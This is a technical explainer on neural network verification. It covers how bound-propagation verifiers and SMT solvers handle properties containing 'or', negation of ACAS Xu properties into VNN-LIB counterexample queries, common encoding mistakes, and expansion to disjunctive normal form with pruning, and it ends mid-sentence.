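# Verifying neural network properties that contain "or": splitting into conjunctive queries and native disjunction support

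## What a bound-propagation verifier can decide in one step

Neural network verification means trying to prove by calculation that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some region, including inputs that are never tested. Such a requirement is called a *property*, and it has the form "if the input lies in this region, then the outputs satisfy that condition". Some properties contain an "or". For example, a collision-avoidance system may have to choose one of two safe manoeuvres. Another rule may apply when an aircraft approaches from the left or from the right. The verifier that won the field's 2026 competition relies on a calculation that has no obvious way to handle an "or". One solution is to rewrite the property as several simpler problems. Another is to use a different kind of solver, which keeps the "or" and handles it during its search.

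Verifiers usually check a property by searching for a counterexample, which is an input inside the region whose outputs break the condition. This search is the *counterexample query*. The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is violated, while UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the property holds. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, uses the same convention, and its specification files define counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool may also stop without deciding and answer "unknown". The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for an unknown, and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

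### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks as a replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of an early prototype made up of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. The designers had discretized two of the system's seven measurements (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory) and trained one network for each combination of values.

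Each network takes the five remaining measurements as inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

It returns five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. These networks are small by current standards, but VNN-COMP still used all 45 in 2026, in 186 separate problems.

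In the original networks, the advisory with the lowest score is selected. This is unusual, and some later versions reverse it. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MathWorks example for MATLAB, multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score is selected instead, which reverses every inequality on the scores. Where Katz and colleagues require the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a threshold in a certain situation, MathWorks requires it to stay above −1500. The two requirements are equivalent, but anyone who combines one version's networks with the other's inequalities will verify the wrong property and get no error message.

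An *input box* gives every input to these networks a lower and an upper limit. For example, a box can limit the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the angle to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and also set limits on the heading and the two speeds. A *literal* is a single linear inequality over the inputs or the outputs. "Clear of conflict scores no higher than weak left" is a literal because it means y_COC − y_WL ≤ 0, where y_COC and y_WL are the two scores.

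### Carrying bounds through two neurons

Bound propagation takes a network f, an input box and one linear expression of the outputs. It returns a number L for which

c·f(x) + d ≥ L for every x in the box.

Here c holds one weight per output and d is a constant. For the literal about clear of conflict and weak left, c has a 1 for the first score, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, and d is 0. If L is above zero, the expression is positive on the whole box, so the literal c·f(x) + d ≤ 0 is false there and the box contains no counterexample that needs this literal.

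A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show where L comes from. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), f(x) = h₁ − h₂,

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, is the larger of z and 0. Let the box be −1 ≤ x ≤ 2. Plotted, f is flat at 0 until x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its true minimum on the box is 0. For a network of realistic size nobody can read the minimum off a plot, and the verifier has to get at it through bounds.

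The additions and multiplications are linear and cause no trouble. The difficulty is the kink in each ReLU. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) is simply z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and returns 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier replaces the kinked function by two straight lines that enclose it. This replacement is the *relaxation*:

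- above: ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the line through the two end points of the curve
- below: ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1

Both neurons of the example are undecided. The input of h₁ runs from −1 to 2, so αx ≤ h₁ ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. The input of h₂ runs from −2 to 1, which gives h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/3 as its upper line. To bound f from below, the verifier needs a lower line for h₁, because f adds it, and an upper line for h₂, because f subtracts it. Substituting both gives

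f(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/3 = (α − 1/3)x − 1/3.

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its minimum over an interval is at one of the endpoints. The minimum is −1 both for α = 0, at x = 2, and for α = 1, at x = −1. The best choice is α = 1/3, which makes the slope zero and the bound −1/3 everywhere. The true minimum is 0, so even this bound is too low by 1/3.

For larger networks, the verifier applies the same substitution backwards, layer by layer, from the output to the input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the full procedure. At each ReLU layer, the verifier uses the lower line for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones. The result is a linear function of the input, a·x + b, that lies below the expression on the whole box. The verifier can minimize this function without a search by setting each input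 to its lower limit where its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit where the coefficient is negative. The procedure also needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron, which the verifier can get by running the same calculation with that neuron as the output.

One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient and runs well on graphics processors. CROWN, the method behind the 2026 winner α,β-CROWN, works this way. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy way of solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) without a linear-programming solver. The slopes α are free parameters, which the variant α-CROWN tunes by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

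Interval bound propagation takes less computation and passes only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron from layer to layer. In the example, the bounds h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 1 give f ≥ −1. This combines the smallest h₁ (at x ≤ 0) with the largest h₂ (at x = 2), although no single x produces both. Linear bounds avoid some of this looseness because they keep x in the formula.

### When the bound is not positive

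Here are three claims about the example network, with the best bound that the relaxation allows (α = 1/3):

| Claim for all x from −1 to 2 | True minimum of the left side | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) + 1/2 > 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | proved |
| f(x) + 1/4 > 0 | 1/4 | −1/12 | open, though the claim is true |
| f(x) − 1/10 > 0 | −1/10 | −13/30 | open, and the claim is false |

The last two rows show why L ≤ 0 proves nothing. The relaxation may be too loose, or there may be a real counterexample, and L alone cannot distinguish the two cases. To answer SAT, a verifier needs a specific input that violates the claim. For the third claim, x = 0 works because f(0) = 0. Tools usually look for such inputs with a separate search that follows the network's gradient towards a violation.

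Some verifiers stop there. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in VNN-COMP 2026, runs a gradient search and then bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither is conclusive. Most verifiers go on to *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into smaller ones, bounds each of them, and splits again wherever the bound is still not positive.

A single split at the box's midpoint, x = 1/2, is enough to prove the second claim. On the left half, the input of h₂ never rises above −1/2, so h₂ is off. With α = 0, the relaxation gives f(x) ≥ 0, and L is 1/4. On the right half, h₁ is always on, and the tighter range for h₂ gives f(x) ≥ x/3 + 1/3, which is at least 1/2, so L is 3/4. Both values of L are positive, so the claim holds on the whole box. The split helped because it fixed the state of one neuron on each half and narrowed the range of any neuron that stayed undecided.

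With several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. The simple rule is to halve the widest. Li and colleagues generally prefer to cut the input with the largest product of width and coefficient size in a·x + b, since that input has the most influence on the bound. α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out before every piece has a positive bound, and the verifier has found no counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

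A verifier can also split on the state of a neuron, with one subproblem assuming that the neuron is on and the other that it is off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and the question is easy to decide. But N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of states, so it matters a great deal which neuron the verifier splits on. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with two inputs and two ReLUs. If the verifier assumes that one ReLU is off, the other must be off too, so the output is 0 and that branch closes immediately. If it assumes instead that the other ReLU is off, the first remains undecided and the search has to continue.

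Plain bound propagation handles these neuron splits badly because a condition such as "this neuron's input is at least zero" usually constrains a mixture of inputs and doesn't describe a smaller box. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Beta-CROWN* by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each split condition and carrying it along with the bounds. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can tune them as it tunes the slopes α. They report verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier branch-and-bound methods that called a linear-programming solver for each subproblem.

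### Where an "or" would have to go

Bounding each linear expression separately over the whole box can fail to prove a true disjunction. Take the property "f(x) > 1/4 or f(x) < 3/4" on the example network. It is true because every number satisfies at least one of the two conditions. But neither condition holds on the whole box, since f is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The true minima of f(x) − 1/4 and 3/4 − f(x) are both −1/4, so even an exact lower bound on either expression is negative. Tighter relaxations cannot help, because which condition holds depends on x, while L is one number for the whole box.

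Something outside the bound calculation therefore has to handle the logic. α,β-CROWN bounds all the alternatives of such a property together and, as Li and colleagues describe, counts a piece of the box as verified once any one bound is positive. In the example, one cut at x = 1/2 is enough, because the verifier can then prove f(x) < 3/4 on the left and f(x) > 1/4 on the right. An "or" between input regions is a different problem, because two separate boxes don't form a single box, and the smallest box containing both also includes the gap between them.

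Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept formulas that combine constraints with "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement. In the usual design, one component picks which constraints to assume true, and another checks whether they can all hold together, for instance as a system of linear inequalities. If they cannot, the solver goes back and tries another alternative. Each choice is a *case split*, and an "or" in the property is another place where the solver can make one.

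The weakness of this approach is that a ReLU is also an "or", because the neuron is either on or off. Written out naively, the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues tested four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries about two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. The researchers' own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It treats a ReLU as a single constraint, first tries to repair a violated one by adjusting values, and splits only after five such attempts on the same neuron. SMT-based verifiers such as Marabou still rely on case splits, but they also compute bounds to find neurons that need no split, so they differ less from branch and bound than they seem to. However, an SMT solver can take an "or" in the property as part of its input,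 whereas bound propagation needs it broken up into single expressions first.

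## Turning the requirement into a search for counterexamples

Someone has to negate a property to turn it into a counterexample query. If R is the input region and S is the safe condition on the outputs, the property is

for every x: if x is in R, then f(x) satisfies S.

A counterexample is therefore an input x for which

x is in R, and f(x) does not satisfy S.

The negation affects only S. An input outside R cannot break the property, so the counterexample query keeps R unchanged. If R consists of several regions joined by "or", as in ACAS Xu property 6, they are still joined by "or" in the query.

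Inside S, "and" and "or" change places. The two rules behind this are De Morgan's laws:

- not (A and B) is the same as (not A) or (not B)
- not (A or B) is the same as (not A) and (not B)

A network breaks an "and" requirement by failing either of its two conditions, but breaks an "or" requirement only by failing both. Applying these rules repeatedly moves the "not" inwards until it reaches the literals, where it reverses the inequality, so not (a ≤ b) becomes a > b, and not (a < b) becomes a ≥ b. The switch between strict and non-strict inequalities matters when two scores are equal.

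The wording of a requirement doesn't reliably show how hard its logic will be for the verifier. When negated, some requirements that give the network a choice become a single conjunctive query, and some that demand one specific answer become an "or".

### Four ACAS Xu properties as formulas

Four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested on the ACAS Xu networks cover the main patterns:

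| Property | Requirement | Safe condition | Counterexample condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | never clear of conflict | "or" of 4 literals | "and" of 4 literals |
| 5 | always strong right | "and" of 4 literals | "or" of 4 literals |
| 7 | never a strong turn | "and" of two "or"s | "or" of two "and"s |
| 8 | clear of conflict or weak left | "or" of two "and"s | "and" of two "or"s |

The formulas below use the original networks, in which the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The scores are y_COC (clear of conflict), y_WL (weak left), y_WR (weak right), y_SL (strong left), and y_SR (strong right).

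**Property 3** concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The input box has the distance and angle limits given as an example in the previous section, a heading of at least 3.10 radians for the intruder, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The network must not advise clear of conflict, so at least one other advisory must have a lower score:

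safe: y_WL < y_COC or y_WR < y_COC or y_SL < y_COC or y_SR < y_COC

counterexample: y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR

The word "never" hides an "or", because the network may give any of four other advisories. Negation removes it and leaves one conjunctive query.

Katz and colleagues proved this property for 42 of the 45 networks and did not test the other three. MathWorks tested all 45 and found violations only in those three. These networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 60, 80 or 100 seconds. With at least a minute left, "clear of conflict" may well be sensible advice. The property is probably too strict for these networks, and negating it correctly would not reveal that.

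**Property 5** concerns a nearby intruder approaching from the left, at a distance of 250 to 400 feet and an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians. It applies to a single network, and the only acceptable advisory is strong right:

safe: y_SR ≤ y_COC and y_SR ≤ y_WL and y_SR ≤ y_WR and y_SR ≤ y_SL

counterexample: y_SR > y_COC or y_SR > y_WL or y_SR > y_WR or y_SR > y_SL

The requirement contains no "or", but there are four ways to violate it. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that none of them occurs, which took a little over five hours.

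**Property 7** forbids both strong turns when the aircraft have a large vertical separation. Its input box is very large, with any angle, any heading and any distance up to 60,760 feet. For each strong turn, some other advisory must have a lower score:

safe: (y_COC < y_SL or y_WL < y_SL or y_WR < y_SL or y_SR < y_SL) and (y_COC < y_SR or y_WL < y_SR or y_WR < y_SR or y_SL < y_SR)

counterexample: (y_SL ≤ y_COC and y_SL ≤ y_WL and y_SL ≤ y_WR and y_SL ≤ y_SR) or (y_SR ≤ y_COC and y_SR ≤ y_WL and y_SR ≤ y_WR and y_SR ≤ y_SL)

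The first bracket of the counterexample means "strong left wins" and the second means "strong right wins". The formula is already in disjunctive normal form, so a verifier can treat each bracket as a separate conjunctive query. But Reluplex timed out on this property, which Katz and colleagues attributed to the large input region and the particular network.

**Property 8** also assumes a large vertical separation, but here the previous advisory was weak left. The intruder's heading is within 0.1 radians of the aircraft's own, and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. The network may either continue with weak left or switch to clear of conflict:

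safe: (y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR) or (y_WL ≤ y_COC and y_WL ≤ y_WR and y_WL ≤ y_SL and y_WL ≤ y_SR)

counterexample: (y_COC > y_WL or y_COC > y_WR or y_COC > y_SL or y_COC > y_SR) and (y_WL > y_COC or y_WL > y_WR or y_WL > y_SL or y_WL > y_SR)

In words, some advisory scores better than clear of conflict and some advisory scores better than weak left. This is the awkward case for bound propagation because each "or" sits inside an "and", so the formula has to be multiplied out before it splits into separate queries. That gives up to 16 combinations before any pruning. Reluplex took about 11 hours to find a counterexample. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

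### Robustness is an "or" over the rival classes

Local robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues define it for an input point x and a distance δ. The network must give the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. These inputs form a box.

Suppose a classifier with K classes predicts the class with the highest score, and the label at x is c. Robustness means that y_c is higher than every other score, which is an "and" of K − 1 literals. The counterexample condition is an "or" of K − 1 literals of the form y_j ≥ y_c, one for each rival class j, so an image classifier with 100 classes has 99 alternatives. VNN-COMP requires this encoding (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

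Property 5 has the same structure, with strong right as the label and four rivals. MathWorks therefore classes it as a robustness requirement, along with properties 6, 9 and 10.

### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

The shared file format for these queries is VNN-LIB. It borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, and keeps the network in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. VNN-COMP has used VNN-LIB since its second edition. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools ended up accepting slightly different dialects. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the successor in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its grammar and exact meaning.

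A version 2.0 file declares the networks with their inputs and outputs, and then lists assertions about them. The query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once, so separate assertions are joined by "and". If Y holds the five ACAS Xu scores in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, the output part of property 8 takes two lines:

```
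(assert (or (> Y[0] Y[1]) (> Y[0] Y[2]) (> Y[0] Y[3]) (> Y[0] Y[4])))
(assert (or (> Y[1] Y[0]) (> Y[1] Y[2]) (> Y[1] Y[3]) (> Y[1] Y[4])))
```

The operator comes first, so `(> Y[0] Y[1])` means that clear of conflict has a higher score than weak left. The file doesn't need the "and" between the formula's two brackets because all assertions must hold together. Further assertions give the lower and upper limits of each input.

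The grammar allows "and" and "or" to contain each other to any depth, and it has six comparisons (<, <=, >, >=, == and !=). It has no "not" or "if … then", so whoever writes the file has to work out the negation first. This doesn't limit what the file can express, because the opposite of each comparison is also one of the six.

The comparison a != b means "a < b or a > b", so a file can contain a disjunction without containing the word "or". For example, if the requirement is that two outputs are always equal, the counterexample condition is a single assertion that they differ. A tool that bounds one linear expression at a time has to handle a < b and a > b as separate cases, because neither covers the other. The comparison == adds no disjunction because it means "a <= b and a >= b".

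A file that follows the grammar may still be too general for a particular tool. Kaulen and colleagues describe a narrower form for VNN-COMP 2025, with "disjunctions over conjunctions" in both the preconditions (the input region) and the postconditions (the output condition). Each part may be an "or" of "and"s, but not an "and" of "or"s. Properties 3, 5 and 7 already fit this form, since a single "and" counts as an "or" with one alternative and a single literal counts as an "and" with one member. Property 8 fits only after it is multiplied out into an "or" of "and"s.

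Ladner and colleagues give the same description, in the same words, for the 2026 competition, but they report a change in the file format. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Tools could read most of the new files and used the version 1.0 file when the new one contained something they could not read. The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 the following year. Even then, a tool may support only part of the language. The standard allows for this by naming subsets of the language and letting tools report which features they accept.

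### Mistakes that still produce an answer

A file with a wrongly negated property is usually still valid, so the solver will return an answer without reporting an error. The most obvious mistake is to assert the safe condition itself, which the early documentation makes easy to do. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the postcondition as the "safe zone", with an "or" for several safe zones, whereas in VNN-COMP the file defines a counterexample.

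In their example, a cruise-control network outputs an acceleration that must stay between −3 and 1. Under the competition's reading, a file that asserts −3 ≤ y ≤ 1 describes a search for an acceptable acceleration. Almost any input produces one, so the verifier answers SAT and a correct network appears to fail. The file should instead assert the violation, y < −3 or y > 1. The symptom of this mistake is an instant SAT on every network, with "counterexamples" whose outputs look acceptable. An UNSAT would be worse, because the tool would report a proof of safety for a network that breaks the requirement on every input in the region.

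Another mistake is to write the four alternatives of property 5 as four separate assertions, which joins them by "and". The solver then looks for an input where strong right has a higher score than all four rivals, making it the worst advisory of the five. A network that always advised weak right would violate property 5 everywhere, yet it would pass this test as long as strong right never had the highest score. The solver would return UNSAT, often quickly, and people rarely investigate that result.

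Using the wrong sign convention for the scores can produce a false SAT or a false UNSAT. In the MathWorks networks, the highest score wins, so running the formula for property 3 on them makes the solver look for inputs where clear of conflict is the worst advisory. Such inputs are probably easy to find in a head-on encounter, so the result is SAT even though the network's behavior is correct. On the three networks that violate property 3, the same formula could give UNSAT if clear of conflict never ranked last, and the solver would miss the real violation.

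A subtler error is to write <= instead of < in the counterexample condition, which counts ties as violations. The example network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is 0 for every x from −1 to 0. The claim f(x) ≥ 0 is true on the box from −1 to 2, so its counterexample condition, f(x) < 0, is UNSAT. If the file has <= instead, the answer becomes SAT, with x = −1 as a supposed counterexample. A ReLU network can be flat over a whole region like this, so ties can occur at many points.

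Replacing > with >= in a counterexample condition is less dangerous than the reverse. It adds ties to the set of counterexamples, so an UNSAT answer still proves the original property, but a SAT answer must be checked for equal scores. Replacing >= with > removes the ties, so the verifier may return UNSAT even when a real violation exists. The non-strict version, with SAT answers checked for ties, is therefore the safe choice for tools that cannot read strict inequalities, such as Agate, a new entry in VNN-COMP 2026 whose parser did not yet support them.

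Rounding makes ties even harder to judge. In Wu (2025), *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, the organisers told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. They decided to publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing a tolerance everywhere can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one, so that two tools with opposite answers would both be right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, but a counterexample that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 still earned full points. The organisers could not use such a counterexample to penalise a tool that had answered UNSAT.

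Most of these mistakes are easy to catch before running a verifier, because the output condition depends only on the scores and not on the network. For property 8, anyone can make up five scores and check the two assertions by hand. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, clear of conflict has the lowest score and the first assertion is false, so this is correctly not a counterexample. With 3, 2, 1, 4 and 5, weak right has the lowest score and both assertions are true, so this is correctly a counterexample. The scores 1, 2, 1, 4 and 5 are a tie between clear of conflict, which is allowed, and weak right, which is not. The formula with >= counts this tie as a counterexample, and the formula with > does not. Which formula is right depends on the advisory that the aircraft's software picks when two scores are equal.

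## Expanding to disjunctive normal form and counting the queries

A correct output condition may still have the wrong shape for a verifier that accepts only conjunctive queries. Such a verifier needs disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an "or" of "and"s of literals. Four steps turn any condition built from "and", "or" and "not" into a set of queries:

1. Push every "not" inwards with De Morgan's laws until it disappears into a literal.
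2. Multiply out. Wherever an "or" sits inside an "and", replace "A and (B or C)" with "(A and B) or (A and C)", and repeat until no "and" contains an "or".
3. Prune. Drop every disjunct that no outputs can satisfy, and every disjunct whose counterexamples the remaining ones already include.
4. Write one conjunctive query for each disjunct that is left, with the same input box in each.

An input in the box is a counterexample if and only if it satisfies at least one disjunct, so the property holds exactly when all the queries are UNSAT.

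The second step can produce too many queries. Each literal counts as one disjunct, an "or" adds the counts of its parts, and an "and" multiplies them. Property 5, an "or" of four literals, gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 queries. Property 7, an "or" of two "and"s, gives 2. Property 8 joins two "or"s of four literals each with an "and", which gives 4 × 4 = 16.

A *clause* is an "or" of literals. In general, n clauses of w literals each, joined by "and", expand to wⁿ disjuncts. Ten clauses of four literals contain only 40 literals, but they expand to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 queries. At one second each, these queries would take about 12 days, and an eleventh clause would raise that to about 49 days. Alternatives in the input region also multiply the count, so Property 6, which has two input boxes and four ways to get the output wrong, needs eight queries.

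### Property 8: sixteen disjuncts, three queries

A network violates property 8 if some advisory scores lower than clear of conflict (COC) and some advisory scores lower than weak left (WL). Each of the 16 disjuncts pairs one advisory that scores lower than COC with one that scores lower than WL. In the table, the first is the row and the second is the column. WR, SL and SR stand for weak right, strong left and strong right.

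| | COC | WR | SL | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WL | contradictory | implies WR/WR | implies SL/SL | implies SR/SR |
| WR | implies WR/WR | keep | covered | covered |
| SL | implies SL/SL | covered | keep | covered |
| SR | implies SR/SR | covered | covered | keep |

The top left cell is y_COC > y_WL and y_WL > y_COC, which no scores can satisfy.

Six cells each imply one of the three on the diagonal. For example, if y_COC > y_WL and y_WL > y_WR, then weak right scores lower than weak left and so also lower than clear of conflict. Every counterexample in this cell is therefore also in the cell WR/WR.

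The six cells marked "covered" are less obvious. Take y_COC > y_WR and y_WL > y_SL. This implies neither WR/WR nor SL/SL on its own. But whichever of weak right and strong left has the lower score is below both allowed advisories, so every counterexample in the cell belongs to WR/WR or to SL/SL. Three disjuncts remain:

(y_COC > y_WR and y_WL > y_WR) or (y_COC > y_SL and y_WL > y_SL) or (y_COC > y_SR and y_WL > y_SR)

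In words, some other advisory scores below both allowed ones.

The result also has a direct proof that doesn't use the table. Suppose the scores violate property 8, and let i be an advisory with the lowest score of all five. Some advisory scores lower than clear of conflict, and i scores no higher than that advisory, so y_i < y_COC. By the same reasoning, y_i < y_WL. Since i scores below both allowed advisories, it must be one of the other three. Conversely, if an advisory scores below both, both original clauses are true.

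Two conjunctive queries could not express the same condition. In the order COC, WL, WR, SL, SR, the scores 1, 2, 0, 5, 5 are a violation because weak right is lowest, and 1, 2, 5, 0, 5 are a violation because strong left is lowest. Their average is 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 5, which is correct behavior because clear of conflict is lowest. If two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities joined by "and", so does their average, so a query that included both violations would also include this correct output. The same argument applies to strong right paired with either of the other two, so the three violations need separate queries.

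The number of disjuncts left depends on how the tool prunes them. Looking for repeated literals removes none of the 16, since each has a different pair of literals. Testing each disjunct for contradictions and comparing disjuncts two at a time removes seven, leaving nine. Getting down to three requires testing a disjunct against several others at once.

If the contradictory disjunct is left in, a verifier that bounds each literal separately can run out of time on it, even though no network could satisfy it. To rule the disjunct out, the verifier has to show that either y_COC > y_WL or y_WL > y_COC is false throughout each piece of the input box. On a piece where the two scores cross, each inequality is true somewhere, so the verifier can't rule out either one, and splitting the piece leaves a smaller one with the same problem. Such crossings are likely because the network may legitimately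 choose either advisory.

Pruning should also come before any change from > to >=. With >=, the contradictory disjunct becomes y_COC = y_WL, and the verifier would return SAT for a harmless tie between two allowed advisories.

### Any number of allowed answers

The proof works for any number of allowed advisories. Suppose a network has m possible answers and the property allows k of them. The counterexample condition has one clause for each allowed answer, with m − 1 alternatives in each, so it expands to (m − 1)ᵏ disjuncts. After pruning, one disjunct remains for each forbidden answer, "this one scores below all the allowed ones", which makes m − k. For the five ACAS Xu advisories:

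| Allowed advisories | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 2 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 |

With one allowed answer, which is the robustness case, there is nothing to prune. As more answers are allowed, the unpruned query count rises, while the pruned count falls because a more permissive requirement actually has fewer ways to fail.

The last two rows also show how much a property's wording affects the number of queries. Property 3 forbids clear of conflict, and its negation is a single conjunctive query. Apart from ties, the property could also be written as "weak left wins, or weak right wins, or strong left wins, or strong right wins", but its negation would then expand to 256 disjuncts. Rewriting Property 7 this way would give 64 instead of 2. If most answers are allowed, it is better to list the forbidden ones.

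For an image classifier with 100 classes and five acceptable labels, the unpruned count is 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, and the pruned count is 95. A tool that wrote out the full expansion first would never reach the pruning step, but pruning after each clause avoids this. The first clause gives 99 disjuncts. Multiplying them by the second gives 9,801, which prune to 98, and multiplying these by the third gives 9,702, which prune to 97. The list never holds more than 9,801 disjuncts, provided the tool tests each disjunct against several others at once.

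### Allowed ranges of output values

Many networks output quantities such as a steering angle or an acceleration, and the property may allow several separate ranges for them. Suppose there are n outputs and k allowed boxes of output values. Each box has 2n limits, and an output vector is outside the box if it breaks at least one of them. A counterexample has to be outside all k boxes, so the expansion has up to (2n)ᵏ disjuncts.

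Take two outputs, u and v, and two allowed squares. In one square both outputs lie between 0 and 1, and in the other both lie between 2 and 3. The expansion has 4² = 16 disjuncts. Two are contradictory, such as "u < 0 and u > 3". Six lie inside another disjunct, and two more lie inside the union of others. Six remain:

- u < 0
- u > 3
- v < 0
- v > 3
- u > 1 and v < 2
- u < 2 and v > 1

Pruning works very well with a single output. Ten separate allowed intervals expand to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 disjuncts, but pruning leaves only 11, one for each gap between or around the intervals. With n outputs, a disjunct needs at most one lower and one upper limit per output, because the tightest limit makes the others redundant. Each limit comes from one of the k boxes or is absent, so at most (k + 1)²ⁿ different disjuncts can remain. For two outputs and ten boxes, this bound is 14,641, compared with about a million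 disjuncts before pruning. For ten outputs and ten boxes, the bound is larger than the unpruned count, so it doesn't guarantee any reduction.

Sometimes pruning cannot remove any disjuncts. Suppose that at least one of ten outputs must stay within its own normal range. A counterexample has all ten outside, each either too low or too high, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. None is contradictory and no two overlap. No two can be merged either, because they differ in at least one output, say output 3. A conjunctive query covering both would include the straight line between a point with output 3 too low and one with output 3 too high. Somewhere on that line, output 3 is within its range and the requirement is met. The property therefore needs at least 1,024 conjunctive queries.

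Literals from different clauses can contradict or imply one another when the clauses compare the same quantities. This happens often in property 8, where both clauses rank the same five scores, but not when the literals are about unrelated outputs.

Control systems often fall between these extremes. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a cruise-control rule that allows three kinds of action. The car may brake at full force. It may hold its relative acceleration at zero if one condition is met, or choose any value between full braking and a maximum if another condition is met. Their conditions are polynomial, but suppose that each were a single linear inequality. There are then two ways not to brake at exactly full force (too much or too little), three ways to break the zero rule and three ways to break the range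 rule, for a total of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 disjuncts. Five are enough:

- the acceleration is below full braking
- it is above the maximum
- it is between full braking and zero, and the range condition fails
- it is above zero, and the range condition fails
- it is above full braking, and both conditions fail

### How existing tools do the expansion

Before general tools existed, researchers did this work by hand. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer point out in *DNNV* (2021) that the original ACAS Xu benchmark came with a custom version of Reluplex for each property. Their framework, also called DNNV, translates a property into the input format of any of 13 verifiers. It negates the property, converts the result to DNF and creates one verification problem per disjunct. It then adds a few layers to the network so that every problem has the same standard form.

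Shriver and colleagues prove that the original network satisfies the property exactly when every resulting problem holds. The theorem covers any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. The core of the proof is the argument above that a counterexample satisfies at least one disjunct, and that any point satisfying a disjunct is a counterexample. The published algorithm has no separate pruning step, but this does not affect the theorem, since redundant problems cannot change the overall answer if the verifier solves them all.

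The proof depends on computer arithmetic in one step, where DNNV replaces a strict inequality such as "expression < b" with "expression ≤ b′", where b′ is the largest representable number below b. The two inequalities are equivalent if the expression always takes a representable value. Over the real numbers, as the researchers acknowledge, there is no largest number below b. A verifier that reasons in exact arithmetic would therefore miss any counterexample for which the expression's value lies between b′ and b, though that gap is extremely narrow.

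Vehicle is a specification language for neural networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) describe an early version in *Vehicle*. Its compiler negates a property that begins with "for all", turning it into a search for a counterexample. A property that begins with "there exists" is already a search. If a property nests one kind of quantifier inside the other, the compiler reports an error. Otherwise, it removes every "if", converts the formula to DNF and puts each disjunct in its own query.

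Their example is a network with over 20,000 nodes that steers a car in a crosswind. Its inputs are the current and previous sensor readings, p and q, and the property requires

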